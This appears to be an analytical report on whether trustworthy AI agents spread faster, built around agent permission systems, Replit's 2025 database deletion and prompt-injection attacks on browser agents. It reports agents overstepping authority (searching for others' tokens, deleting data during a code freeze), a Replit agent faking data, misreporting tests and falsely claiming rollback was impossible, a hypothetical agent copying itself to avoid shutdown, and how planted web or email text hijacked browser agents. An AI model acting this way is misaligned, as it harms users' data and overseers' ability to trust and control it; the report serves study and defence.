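# The deployment of unreliable AI agents despite publicized failures

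## What AI agents are, and the argument their spread bears on

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools. It can run commands on a computer, click through a website or send email, whereas a chatbot only returns text for a person to use. Coding agents change software, browser agents operate websites, and workflow agents carry out office processes across a company's systems. All three came into wide use from 2025 on, when their failures were public knowledge. Some had deleted production databases, which hold the live data a running service depends on.

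This history bears on a dispute within AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Some people in the field argue that making agents trustworthy speeds up their deployment. Others reply that agents spread whether or not they are trustworthy. Trustworthiness here means how dependably an agent does what its user wants and stays within what the user authorized, so it includes both reliability and alignment with the user's intent.

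Much of the data on how people use agents comes from companies that sell them. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, has published a good deal of it and earns more when people use agents more.

### How an agent works

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy post from April 2026, describes an agent as having four parts. The model is the trained AI. The harness is the layer of instructions and guardrails around it. The tools are the services the model can use, and the environment is where the agent runs, including the files, websites and systems it can reach.

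A language model can only produce text. To let it act, the harness sends it the user's request and a list of tools. The model can respond with a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that names a tool and specifies its inputs. The harness runs the tool and sends the result back to the model, which uses it to choose the next step. This repeats until the model responds without a tool call.

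Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers, follows one job through this cycle. A user asks Claude to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. Claude first calls a tool to run the project's tests, and three fail. It then reads auth.ts and the test file. In the next round it edits auth.ts and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Finally, it tells the user that the bug is fixed, and the loop ends because that message contains no tool call.

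The user typed one request. Nobody wrote those steps down beforehand, and each call depended on what the previous one had returned. A bigger job can chain dozens of calls, and the loop runs until the model stops by itself unless the developer caps the number of rounds or the cost. A user who starts an agent therefore does not know exactly which commands it will run.

### Permission prompts, and the ways around them

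A permission prompt is a request for the user to approve one action before the agent takes it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code in Manual mode stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (commands a person would type into a terminal) or reach the network. Reading files in the project needs no approval. The job above would bring up three prompts, one before the first test run, one before the edit and one before the second test run. If the user refuses, the session continues, and the model receives the rejection as the result of its call. It then usually tries something else or reports that it could not proceed.

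An allow-rule is a saved setting that lets a class of actions run without a prompt. A rule for the test command removes the two prompts for the test runs but not the one for the edit. Some rules are much broader. A rule that allows any Python command allows any program the model writes in Python, including one that deletes files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) treats such rules as practically the same as permission to run anything.

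Bypass mode turns off the prompts for all but a few catastrophic commands, such as one that wipes the user's home directory. Otherwise, a job runs from start to finish without the user's approval, even if the agent deletes something. Anthropic advises using the mode only in an isolated environment where the agent cannot cause damage, and the command-line option that switches it on has "dangerously" in its name.

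A sandbox limits what a command can reach once it runs, rather than deciding whether the command needs approval. The University of Vermont explains in guidance for its users that Claude Code checks permission rules before a tool runs, while the operating system enforces the sandbox whatever the command does. Claude Code can be set to run sandboxed commands without a prompt. Both test runs would then run without one, unless the tests needed a server outside the permitted list, in which case Claude Code would fall back on the ordinary rules and prompts. The edit would still bring up a prompt in Manual mode, because the sandbox governs shell commands and the edit goes through a separate tool. Sandboxing also takes upkeep, since each new capability needs configuring, and work that requires the network or the host machine breaks the isolation.

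Claude Code also has an auto mode, in which a second model, a classifier, approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic introduced it partly because users were approving nearly every permission prompt, and by November 2026 it was the default for interactive terminal sessions.

Instructing the agent to leave something alone is weaker than any of these settings. Anthropic says that Claude Code, not the model, enforces the permission rules, so an instruction in the prompt affects what the model tries to do but not what the program allows. The auto-mode classifier reads such instructions and blocks actions that violate them, but an instruction can be lost when the software summarizes a long session.

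Some of an agent's mistakes are also easier to undo than others. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a user can reverse a bad edit. But this feature cannot reverse changes to databases or other remote systems, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*.

### Four sources of dangerous actions

An engineering post of March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous:

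- Overeager behavior. The agent understands the goal and oversteps its authority in pursuing it: a login fails partway through a task, and the agent searches the machine for other people's access tokens.
- Honest mistakes. The agent deletes a resource that it takes for a test copy, when other people are in fact using it.
- Prompt injection. Someone plants text in a web page, file or message, and the agent obeys it as if it came from the user: an email tells the agent to forward the last ten messages to a stranger, and it does.
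- A misaligned model. The agent pursues a goal of its own: to take an invented case, it copies itself to an outside server so that its user cannot shut it down.

Anthropic wrote in the same post that it did not currently see misaligned models in practice, but it had seen the other sources. Its internal incident log included an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches, or parallel versions, of a project's code on a remote server, and another that tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic attributed these incidents to overeagerness, which is hard to catch because there is no hostile reasoning to find. The agent is solving the problem but takes an otherwise sensible step that the user hasn't authorized.

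Any of the four causes could lead to the same deletion, and the owner loses the data in every case, but the remedies differ. An agent that knows more about its surroundings might stop making honest mistakes and still be just as likely to use a password that nobody gave it. Progress on any of the four makes an agent more trustworthy and so, presumably, easier to sell.

### The speed-up claim

The speed-up claim is that making agents trustworthy leads to their wide and autonomous deployment sooner. A company hesitates to give an agent access to its systems because the agent might damage them. When researchers make damage less likely, the company goes ahead sooner and with fewer people supervising the agent. *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* presents this as good news. It argues that aligned AI becomes the competitive choice once its better and more dependable decisions have commercial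 value, much as solar power spread when it became cheap. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers. The method began as alignment work, and nearly all the leading developers now use it.

The same mechanism is more worrying to people who fear what widely deployed agents might do. *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a digest of a 2020 report, warns that solving some problems of aligning one AI system with one person could speed up the deployment of powerful AI.

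How much this should trouble a safety researcher depends on how companies decide when to release an agent. If a company releases an agent once its reliability passes a fixed level, research that raises reliability brings the release forward, but the released agent is exactly as reliable as it would have been without the research. If the company instead releases the agent once the sum of its reliability and speed passes a fixed level, the research still brings the release forward, but the released agent is more reliable and somewhat slower than it would otherwise have been.

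People who work on AI safety worry most about agents with broad powers and little supervision, where one rare failure could do irreversible harm. If their work removes the frequent small failures, companies may deploy such agents before anyone has dealt with the rare large ones. The company that decides on the release bears only part of the possible harm, so it may accept more risk than everyone else would. But a more trustworthy agent also does less damage in use. The claim that safety work speeds up deployment does not by itself show that the resulting harm would outweigh this benefit.

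### The reply, in three strengths

The reply is that agents spread whether or not anyone makes them trustworthy. People mean rather different things by this.

The strong form of the reply is that trustworthiness has no effect on how far or how fast agents spread. On this view, price, ability and competition determine this, so researchers who make agents safer do not speed up deployment. The moderate form is that trustworthiness has a small effect, so safety work has the drawback of bringing deployment forward, though its benefits could easily outweigh this. The weak form is only that agents are widely deployed even when they are untrustworthy, though they would spread faster if they were trustworthy.

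The weak form and the speed-up claim can both be true, because agents may spread early despite their faults and then spread faster as the faults disappear. A long record of people adopting agents they knew to be faulty would therefore establish the weak form. It would not show how much faster people would have adopted better agents, which a researcher worried about hastening deployment needs to know.

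### How many people use agents, and how much they let them do

"Deployment" covers both breadth of use, which is how many people and companies use agents, and depth of autonomy, which is how much those agents do without a person approving or checking it. Either can change without the other. A firm that gives every engineer a coding agent but requires approval of every command has broad use with little autonomy. A single programmer who leaves an agent running overnight in bypass mode gives it a lot of autonomy but adds only one user.

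An agent's autonomy depends on more than the model's capability. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can choose an agent's autonomy as a design decision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions, describes autonomy as a property of a deployment rather than of a model, because it results from the model's behavior, the user's supervision and the product's design.

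Anthropic's own figures show that the depth and breadth of agent use don't always rise together. Anthropic measured depth by how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Half of these stretches lasted less than about 45 seconds. The length that only one stretch in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Then the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and the longest stretches became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suspected that the larger and more varied body of users had changed the mix of work, and that people back from the holidays had brought more tightly defined tasks. The measure is also imperfect, since a faster model finishes the same work in less time. For breadth, a later Anthropic report found that the share of projects on GitHub, where many developers keep their code,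 with signs of coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

The reply could be right about how widely people will use agents but wrong about how much they will let agents do unsupervised. People might install agents with little regard for their faults, yet refuse to leave them unsupervised until those faults are gone.

### What would tell the forms apart

Refused deployments give the most direct test. A company that wanted an agent and could afford it, but turned it down for lack of trust, is a counterexample to the strong form. Many such companies would also count against the moderate form. They are hard to find because companies announce what they launch more readily than what they decline, and a company that cites a lack of trust may also have had budget or legal concerns.

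The change in use after an agent becomes more trustworthy is informative if little else changes. The strong form of the argument predicts no change in use, and the moderate form predicts a slight rise. A large rise would support the speed-up claim, but it would also be compatible with the weak form. New models tend to be more capable as well as more dependable, however, so it is hard to tell which improvement users are responding to. Users' trust can also grow through habit while the agent stays the same. In Anthropic's study, the longest stretches of work lengthened smoothly, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic named growing trust among experienced users as one possible cause, along with more ambitious tasks and a better product.

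If use of an agent falls after news spreads that it destroyed somebody's data, that counts against the strong form of the argument. Steady use is consistent with all three forms, because users may have already known and accepted the risk, and because a fast-growing product can lose customers to a scandal and still grow. The number of users may also be the wrong measure. After a deletion, a company can keep its agent but remove the agent's access to the production database, which reduces the depth of use without changing its breadth.

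## Coding agents that deleted data from July 2025, and whether use fell

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database. The company lets people build software by describing it in ordinary language. Its agent writes the code, sets up the database and puts the finished app online. This is called vibe coding, and Replit sells it mainly to people who cannot program, so many of its customers would struggle to check what the agent does.

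The customer was Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community and events business for founders of subscription software companies. His trial of Replit lasted 12 days, according to NDTV. He posted about it on X throughout, so the case is well documented, though mostly from his side.

### The trial and the deletion

The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) follows Lemkin's posts day by day. On July 12 he wrote happily about a prototype he had built in a few hours. By July 17 he had run up $607.70 in extra charges in three and a half days, on top of his $25-a-month plan. He expected to spend $8,000 a month at that rate, and wrote that he wasn't even mad about it.

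Lemkin's app was a database of contacts at software companies. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was not to change anything without his permission. On July 18 he posted that the agent had deleted the entire database during the freeze. The database had held 1,206 records of executives and about as many of companies.

According to SaaStr's later account, Replit gave each app a single database for both testing and live use, so an agent working on a draft of the app could reach the real records. SaaStr conceded that no one there had considered that testing and live use might share a database. The freeze existed only as an instruction. Lemkin counted eleven warnings in capital letters, but the agent kept changing code because Replit had no setting comparable to Claude Code's permission rules that could have stopped it.

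Why the agent ran the command is less clear. When Lemkin questioned it, it replied that it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty, and had run commands without permission. But a model's explanation of its earlier behavior is also generated text and may be wrong, and this one contained at least one error. According to Fortune, the agent also wrote that it had destroyed months of work, when the project was about nine days old. The Stack pointed out that Lemkin never posted his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the agent misidentified the data it was deleting or disregarded the freeze to finish its task.

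### False statements, and the return of the data

The agent had been giving Lemkin false information before it deleted anything. He complained that it hid bugs behind invented data and reports, and that it misreported the result of a unit test, which checks one small piece of a program. In a video, he described a database of 4,000 fictional people.

After the deletion, the agent falsely told Lemkin that Replit could not roll back the database and that every version was gone. He tried the rollback anyway, and on July 19 he posted that it had worked. Replit also confirmed that it had restored the data from a backup, according to SFist (2025).

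Headlines called all this lying and a cover-up. SaaStr itself gives a more ordinary explanation for the wrong answer about the rollback, which is that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and answered confidently anyway. That doesn't account for the fictional people. SaaStr believes it nearly lost the data because of the wrong answer, since a user who trusts such an answer stops looking for the backup. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge a claim like that.

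The lasting damage was modest. Lemkin told his followers that the records were real but the app was a demo, and he estimated that he had lost about 100 hours of work, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. The Stack thought "production" overstated the status of a project he had started a few days earlier to see what Replit could do. A customer who gets his records back within a day or so has much less reason to leave than a business that permanently loses its orders, so the case is a fairly weak test of how users react to a destructive agent.

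### What Replit changed

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, responded on July 20 that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible, and he promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. He added that his team had worked through the weekend and had begun to separate development databases from production databases automatically.

With the separation, each app has two databases, one for development and one for production. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes how the agent makes its changes in the development copy and the developer has to move them into production by hand. If the agent wipes the database while working on a draft, only test data is lost. Replit released the feature in beta for new apps first and told customers that it would convert existing apps later. Its 2026 documentation, *Production Databases*,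 treats the arrangement as standard.

Replit also let customers restore an earlier state of an app, including its data, with one click. It gave the agent access to the backup documentation it had lacked in July, and it added Plan Mode, in which the agent discusses an app with the user but doesn't change any code.

Replit's changes reduced the harm that an agent could do if it ignored instructions, but they did not make the agent more likely to respect a code freeze. On July 20, seconds after Lemkin posted that apps like Replit could not enforce a freeze, the agent broke his again. SaaStr doubted that a planning mode would solve the problem, because the agent could still ignore a freeze whenever the user switched back to building.

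SaaStr dates the announcement to within 72 hours of the incident. The company probably would not have worked through a weekend on it if it believed customers didn't care about deleted data, though embarrassment in the press may have been reason enough.

### Whether Lemkin stopped using it

After the deletion, Lemkin wrote, "I will never trust Replit again," in a post that Analytics India Magazine quoted. He was using it again on July 19, and the next day he called Masad's changes "mega improvements". On July 22, a day after trying a competing product, he explained why he was staying. He said he felt no loyalty to the company and was "not even a fan at this point", but the app still had advantages, the first being that he knew how to use it. In another post that day, he wrote that AI agents are incredibly powerful and cannot be trusted, and that anyone using one must know exactly which data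 it can touch.

He kept using an agent he publicly called untrustworthy, partly because learning a different one would have taken effort, but he changed the work he gave it. In a later SaaStr newsletter, *We've Now Shipped 3 Vibe Coded Apps to Production*, he reported three Replit apps in public use, all finished within 30 days. The contact database from July was not among them; he no longer fully understood how it worked and could not make it secure enough.

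Lemkin kept more than ten years of SaaStr's articles on WordPress, a long-established publishing system, because he would not give the agent access to them. For a calculator that estimates what a start-up is worth, he first worked out the formulas in Claude, then gave Replit finished tables to put on a page. Even so, an agent's rounding mistake made the valuations of deals under $5 million wrong by 37%, and nobody caught it for three weeks.

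By the end of the year, Lemkin was describing the agent as a member of his team, and SaaStr (2025) counted more than ten apps on Replit with over 750,000 uses between them. He attributed the change to a new version of the agent that could take far more of SaaStr's code and earlier decisions into account. He wrote that his first project had failed because he had chosen too complex an app and the agent had been too immature. *Lovable and Replit Hit Scale* (2026) reported 12 or more apps and over a million uses by February 2026.

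Both sides of the dispute can use this history. Lemkin's return within a day supports the weak form of the reply, that people deploy agents they know to be untrustworthy. His use grew over the following months, after Replit had separated the databases and improved the agent, and he credits the improvement. That fits the speed-up claim, but the new agent was more capable as well as more dependable, and he doesn't separate the effects of the two.

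Lemkin is also an unusual customer. He makes his living from an audience of software founders, he presented his results at Replit's offices, and Replit later published a success story about him, titled *Jason Lemkin Transforms SaaStr with Replit*. Anyone who read about the deletion and quietly canceled a subscription left no comparable public record.

### Replit's revenue before and after

Replit's sales are a broader measure of use. Such companies usually measure sales by annualized revenue, which is roughly the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. SaaStr's *The $10M-$100M ARR Sprint* reports the figure Masad announced in June 2025, a month before the deletion. Replit (2025) gave a new figure in September, when it raised $250 million from investors.

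Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, publishes its own estimates. Its *Replit at $106M ARR* covers the months before the deletion. *Replit at $253M ARR growing 2,352% YoY* (Asplund) and *Replit passes $500M/year* (Asplund, 2026) give the later figures.

| Date | Figure from Replit | Estimate by Sacra |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $10 million | $16 million |
| June 2025 | $100 million | $106 million |
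| September 2025 | $150 million | |
| October 2025 | | $253 million |
| End of 2025 | | $300 million |
| April 2026 | | $525 million |

The two columns don't fully agree. Going from $150 million in September to $253 million in October would mean growth of almost 70% in about a month. Replit's press release may have used an outdated figure, or Sacra's estimate may have been too high. Later claims are even less reliable. Blasting News' *Replit, Masad e il pivot da un miliardo* (2026) reported that the company was on course for $1 billion by the middle of 2026, which is hard to reconcile with Sacra's April estimate. ZDNet Korea's *리플릿, '바이브 코딩' 열풍에 기업가치 90억 달러 돌파* gives $1 billion as Replit's target for the end of that year.

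Replit's revenue did not fall after the deletion. Sacra estimates that annualized revenue grew by about 37% a month in the first half of 2025 and about 24% a month from June to October, but the amount added each month rose from about $15 million to about $37 million. Young companies usually grow by smaller percentages as they get bigger, so the percentage might have dropped without any deletion. Investors were not put off, and valued Replit at $3 billion in September 2025 and $9 billion in March 2026.

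Revenue can also grow while customers leave. Sacra put Replit's paying customers at 175,000 in June 2025, up from 15,000 a year earlier, and average revenue per user tripled over the same period, from about $192 to $575. A customer spending $8,000 a month, as Lemkin expected to, brings in as much as 320 customers on the $25 plan. Hundreds of cautious beginners could have left in July without noticeably reducing revenue, provided a few heavy users stayed. Replit's count of more than 40 million users doesn't show whether paying customers left, since nearly all of those users paid nothing.

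### Why growth does not show that the deletion had no effect

In a market growing this fast, Replit's revenue could rise even if the deletion caused a serious loss. Measuring that loss would require knowing how much Replit would have earned without the deletion. For example, if its annualized revenue would otherwise have reached $300 million in October 2025, instead of the $253 million that Sacra estimated, the deletion would have cost it $47 million in annualized revenue, even though sales had more than doubled since June.

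Replit's competitors offer a rough substitute for the missing comparison. Lovable, which also sells vibe coding to non-programmers, had annualized revenue of $100 million in July 2025, by Sacra's estimate, and *Lovable and Replit Hit Scale* put it at $300 million in February 2026. Annualized revenue at Cursor, a coding tool popular with professional programmers, rose from $500 million in May 2025 to more than $2 billion in early 2026, according to Sacra and Blasting News. Replit's nearly tripled, from $106 million in June 2025 to $300 million at the end of the year, and by April 2026 it was about five times the June figure.

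Replit didn't fall behind its competitors after the deletion, which suggests that it didn't lose large numbers of customers to them. This is the best evidence that the lasting damage to its sales was small, but it has two weaknesses.

The story may have put people off vibe coding in general, since Lemkin complained that no vibe coding app could enforce a code freeze. If so, Lovable would have lost customers too, which would make it a poor comparison for Replit.

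Replit also repaired the fault within days and publicized the fix widely, so its later sales can't show what would have happened if it had left live data within the agent's reach. If the fix kept customers, safety mattered a good deal to sales, even though growth was smooth. The stronger claim that trustworthiness makes no difference to how agents spread needs evidence about a vendor that did nothing after such a failure.

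Replit's growing share of revenue from large companies fits the idea that safeguards helped. Cadena 3's *Replit deja de colaborar con Anthropic* reported that in October 2026 Masad declined to give a revenue figure but said contracts with large companies had risen from 2% of revenue the year before to about 15%. He also argued that agents need a proper environment, with sandboxing, error recovery and access controls, and that a company with all this can deploy AI safely. That is close to the speed-up claim, though Replit sells such an environment. SaaStr had written after the deletion that giving agents broad access to live systems was incompatible with what large companies require, so separating the databases may have removed a real obstacle. But Replit also opened new sales channels to large companies in 2026, which could explain the rise.

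Meanwhile, Replit gave its agents more independence. In November 2026 it introduced Missions, in which a user sets a goal, a budget and some limits, and a group of agents plans and carries out the work (Replit, 2026). The suggested goals include winning a company's first ten large customers. In Replit's example, the agents built a system to monitor its apps in two days for at most $3,000. Sixteen months earlier, the company had apologized after one of its agents deleted data during a code freeze. The announcement shows how much autonomy Replit was willing to sell, but not how many customers used Missions.

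### Coding agents as a whole

Other makers of coding agents grew too. Cognition (2026), which makes Devin, announced in September that its annualized revenue had passed $1 billion, less than two years after Devin became generally available.

The GitHub figure, from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), is a wider measure because it isn't limited to one vendor's customers. But a doubling doesn't show what share of projects used agents, since the share could have risen from 3% to 7% or from 30% to 70%. The figure also counts a project in which an agent fixed one typo the same as one that an agent wrote entirely.

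The same report also examines how people used Claude Code, based on about 400,000 sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript and sorted it by the kind of work. Sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of the total, while those spent deploying, configuring and running software rose from 14% to 21%. Wrong commands are most likely to hit a system that people depend on during this second kind of work. A larger share of use was therefore going to the kind of task that had gone wrong for Lemkin, at a time when his story was widely known.

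Users also left most of the details to the agent. They made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only about 20% of those about how to do it, such as which commands to run. The agent took about ten actions per prompt on average, and sometimes more than a hundred.

The report's success figures may help explain why people accept the risk. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success only if the transcript held hard evidence, such as passing tests. People whom the model rated as novices at their task met that standard in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or higher. But novices got at least part of what they wanted in 77% of sessions, and the more experienced groups did in over 90%. An agent that helps most days and very rarely destroys something can seem worth the risk, particularly to someone who has a backup.

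These numbers warrant some caution. Anthropic sells the product, its own model did the grading, and nobody checked whether the work still worked after the session ended. The data also overrepresent satisfied users, because a person who gave up on Claude Code after a bad experience in November contributed no sessions in April. They don't show how many users had left.

Companies also differ in how much room they have for error. Fortune (2026) reported in March that 70% to 90% of Anthropic's code was AI-generated, and that one of Spotify's chief executives had said his best developers had written no code themselves since December. It contrasted these claims with Amazon's recent trouble with AI-assisted coding. It argued that a small team can move fast and withstand a mistake, whereas a single faulty release at a company like Amazon can affect millions of customers. Large companies also tend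 to run old, tangled software, which makes it harder for them to repeat the gains that start-ups report.

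## Browser agents and personal assistants released with a known weakness, 2025 to 2026

Replit fixed the problem behind the July 2025 deletion within days by giving each app a separate database for live data. The companies that make browser agents had no such fix for prompt injection, in which an agent obeys instructions planted in the text it reads. Perplexity, Anthropic and OpenAI all knew of this weakness before they released their products, and all three have said publicly that it is unsolved. They differed in how they staged access and whether they waited for their own test results to improve.

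### Why prompt injection is hard to remove

When a user asks a browser agent to summarize a page, the model receives the request together with a stranger's text, and the wording doesn't prove who wrote which part. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib traced a weakness in Perplexity's Comet browser to this problem. Comet passed part of the page to its model without separating it from the user's instructions.

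Clearer labels showing where text comes from help, but an attacker can imitate them. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), a security firm's account of its work for Perplexity, describes an assistant that often acted on page text falsely presented as coming from the user or the system. Developers also train models to recognize planted instructions and run separate programs that scan pages for them. Both defenses rely on examples of known attacks, so a new attack may get past them.

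The harm is greater when the agent is signed in to its user's accounts. Browsers normally enforce a same-origin policy, which stops code on one website from reading data that belongs to another, so a malicious page cannot read a visitor's email in another tab. An agent can open both the page and the email because it acts with the user's logins, so an attacker who controls the agent can read the email without violating the policy. Chaikin and Sahib pointed out that the attacker doesn't need a website, since a comment on a social media site can contain the instructions.

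Anthropic said in November 2025 that browser agents are more exposed to attack than other agents because every page, advertisement and embedded document they load could contain malicious instructions, and because they can do many things an attacker might want, such as filling in forms and downloading files.

The surest remedies make the agent less useful. An agent with no access to a mailbox cannot leak it, but it can't answer the mail either. Chaikin and Sahib recommended four measures:

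- keep the page's text separate from the user's instructions;
- check each action independently against what the user asked for;
- require the user's confirmation for sensitive steps, such as sending an email;
- keep agentic browsing apart from ordinary browsing, so that nobody enters it by accident.

Two Brave employees reported a flaw in Perplexity's browser. Brave makes a competing browser and was building its own agent, so it had a commercial interest in the subject. But Perplexity acknowledged the flaw, and other researchers found similar ones.

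Developers usually measure this weakness by the attack success rate, the share of test attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Even a low rate can matter, because one planted text can reach many agents. If an attack works 1% of the time and 10,000 agents read it, about 100 users are harmed. The rate also depends on how good the test attacks are, so the same agent can score well on one test and badly on another.

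### Comet

Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, hired Trail of Bits to attack Comet in April 2025, about three months before launch. The testers built several working attacks, each of which sent the user's Gmail messages to an outside server when the user had asked only for a summary of a web page. Trail of Bits published its findings in February 2026, with a statement from Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, that the audit had helped the company close these gaps before launch.

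Perplexity released its Comet browser on July 9, 2025, to subscribers on a $200-a-month plan and some people from a waitlist. Sixteen days later, Chaikin and Sahib reported an attack that could take over a user's Perplexity account. Perplexity had a partial fix within two days. By August 13 the attack no longer seemed to work, and the researchers published their findings on August 20. Further testing after publication showed that the fix was still incomplete. Perplexity's head of communications said the company had fixed the problem, according to PPC Land, an online advertising news site.

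LayerX, another security firm, reported a different attack in late August. PPC Land wrote that Perplexity had allegedly dismissed that report as showing "no security impact". On October 1, Brave found another weakness in how Comet's assistant read screenshots.

Perplexity made Comet free for everyone the next day, when the August weakness had been public for six weeks. It had presumably planned the release by then, so the timing doesn't show that it ignored Brave's latest finding. On October 22, the day after Brave published the screenshot attack, Perplexity's security team wrote that prompt injection "remains an unsolved problem across the industry". By November, Comet was also available on Android, and a Perplexity spokesperson said that many phone makers and wireless companies wanted to include it in their products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Perplexity Debuts AI Browser on Mobile,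 Extending Google Rivalry* (2025).

Perplexity attributed the pace of the rollout to demand, claiming that millions of people had joined the waitlist and that no other AI product that year was as sought after, PPC Land reported. The company also had a commercial reason to want many users soon. Its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, had said in May 2025 that a browser would let it collect data outside its own app and build better profiles for advertising. The AI Agent Index, a catalog of agents hosted at MIT, found no AI safety or trust framework for Comet, though it listed compliance with general data-security standards.

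Comet fits the weak form of the reply, because Perplexity gave more people access while researchers were still finding ways to make the assistant act against its user. However, Perplexity is the only source for the size of the waitlist, and nobody knows how many more people would have installed a browser without the weakness.

### Claude in Chrome

In late August 2025, Anthropic announced its own browser agent, Claude for Chrome (now Claude in Chrome), an extension that reads pages, clicks and types in the user's existing browser. *Piloting Claude in Chrome*, published at launch, reported the attack success rates. Anthropic limited the pilot to 1,000 subscribers to its expensive Max plan and promised to widen access gradually as it developed stronger safety measures.

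Anthropic's test for the pilot consisted of 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Without the new safeguards, 23.6% of attacks succeeded. In one successful attack, an email led Claude to delete the user's messages without asking. With the safeguards, the rate fell to 11.2%. On a separate set of four attack types specific to browsers, it fell from 35.7% to zero. Anthropic ran these tests in an experimental autonomous mode, so the results did not depend on a user stopping an attack. It also blocked the extension from financial sites and advised testers to avoid legal and medical ones.

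About one attack in nine still worked. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (Willison, 2025) credited Anthropic with devoting most of its announcement to the risks. Two days earlier, Simon Willison, an independent programmer who writes about language model security, had predicted that the whole idea of an agentic browser extension was "fatally flawed" and that nobody could build one safely.

Access then widened in stages:

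| Date | Who could use it | Attack success rate published by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | 1.4%, with Claude Opus 4.5 |
| December 2025 | All paid plans | No new rate in the announcement |
| 2026, general release | All paid plans, with automatic approval of actions | 0% to 0.3% with the newest models, on a harder test |

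Anthropic wrote in November that the improvements had informed its decision to open the extension to every Max subscriber. The 1.4% came from a new test, in which an automated attacker had 100 attempts in each environment and combined techniques known to work, so it isn't directly comparable with the 11.2%. The new test also covered older configurations, which allows a fair comparison. With the original safeguards, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 10.7% of the time. Improving only the safeguards cut that to 2.0%, while changing only the model, to Opus 4.5, cut it to 7.6%. Most of the gain therefore came from security work rather than a more capable model. In Replit's history, these two effects can't be separated.

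Every paid plan already had access to Claude in Chrome, but the general release let the agent act without asking the user about each step, under the same kind of classifier as Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic writes in *Claude in Chrome is generally available* that its defenses gave it the confidence to make this change. The classifier matches one of Chaikin and Sahib's recommendations, an independent check on each action, but departs from another because it replaces many of the confirmations users used to give. Users can turn automatic approval off.

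By then, none of the attacks in the pilot's test succeeded against the newest models, so Anthropic replaced it with a test that used stronger attacks from professional testers. On the new test, attacks that reached Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 16.7% of the time, even with the strongest safeguards of November 2025. With newer safeguards, no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5.

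Anthropic relied on a measured attack success rate of 1.4% when it opened the extension to all Max subscribers. That measurement was too favorable, since better attackers could have succeeded about 16.7% of the time, and this weakens Anthropic's account that safety guided the rollout. The company had warned at the time that even a 1% rate was a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune.

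This order of events still supports the speed-up claim. Anthropic said in advance that access would depend on safety, held the product back while the attack success rate was 11.2%, and widened access after the rate fell. If trustworthiness hadn't affected its decisions, Anthropic would have had no reason to start with 1,000 users or to wait for better safeguards before making automatic approval standard.

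Anthropic may have had other reasons to release the extension in stages. It never published a rate at which it would release the extension, only an aim of getting "much closer to zero", so outsiders can't check whether the November figure met a standard set beforehand. During the pilot, Anthropic also added scheduled tasks and work across several tabs. Companies often offer an unfinished product to their highest-paying customers first, too. Comet went from its first subscribers to the general public in twelve weeks, and Claude in Chrome took a little under four months to reach all of Anthropic's paying customers. If safety delayed Anthropic at all, the delay in reaching those customers may have been a matter of weeks. But Claude in Chrome still requires a paid plan, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*.

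In its announcement, Anthropic described browser-using AI as inevitable and said that the agents already emerging elsewhere made its safety work urgent. By that reasoning, a company that waits until its product is safe leaves users with less safe products from other companies in the meantime.

### ChatGPT Atlas

OpenAI released its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, on October 21, 2025. In Atlas's agent mode, ChatGPT views pages, clicks and types in the user's browser. Also on October 21, Brave published the screenshot attack on Comet. Brave called prompt injection "a systemic challenge facing the entire category of AI-powered browsers" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

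Within days of the launch of OpenAI's Atlas browser, users were posting successful attacks on it. Fortune (2025) reported one that worked through the clipboard, where a computer keeps copied text. It also reported that Atlas had launched with safeguards, including a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's account credentials, and Watch Mode, which helps keep the user's attention on the agent while it operates on sensitive sites. *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, an account of Brave's security research, claims that OpenAI had adopted several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas. Public criticism of Comet, a competing browser, may therefore have made Atlas safer, but it did not stop OpenAI from releasing it.

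The logged-out mode removes much of what an attacker could steal, but it also prevents the agent from doing many of the tasks people want it for, such as sorting their mail or changing an existing booking. Users therefore have to choose between the safer setting and the more useful one for each task.

Two months after the launch, OpenAI conceded that prompt injection, like scams on the web, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that agent mode "expands the security threat surface" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, to automate the search for attacks on its own agent, and then patched what it found. That approach assumes the agent is already in use and that new attacks will keep coming.

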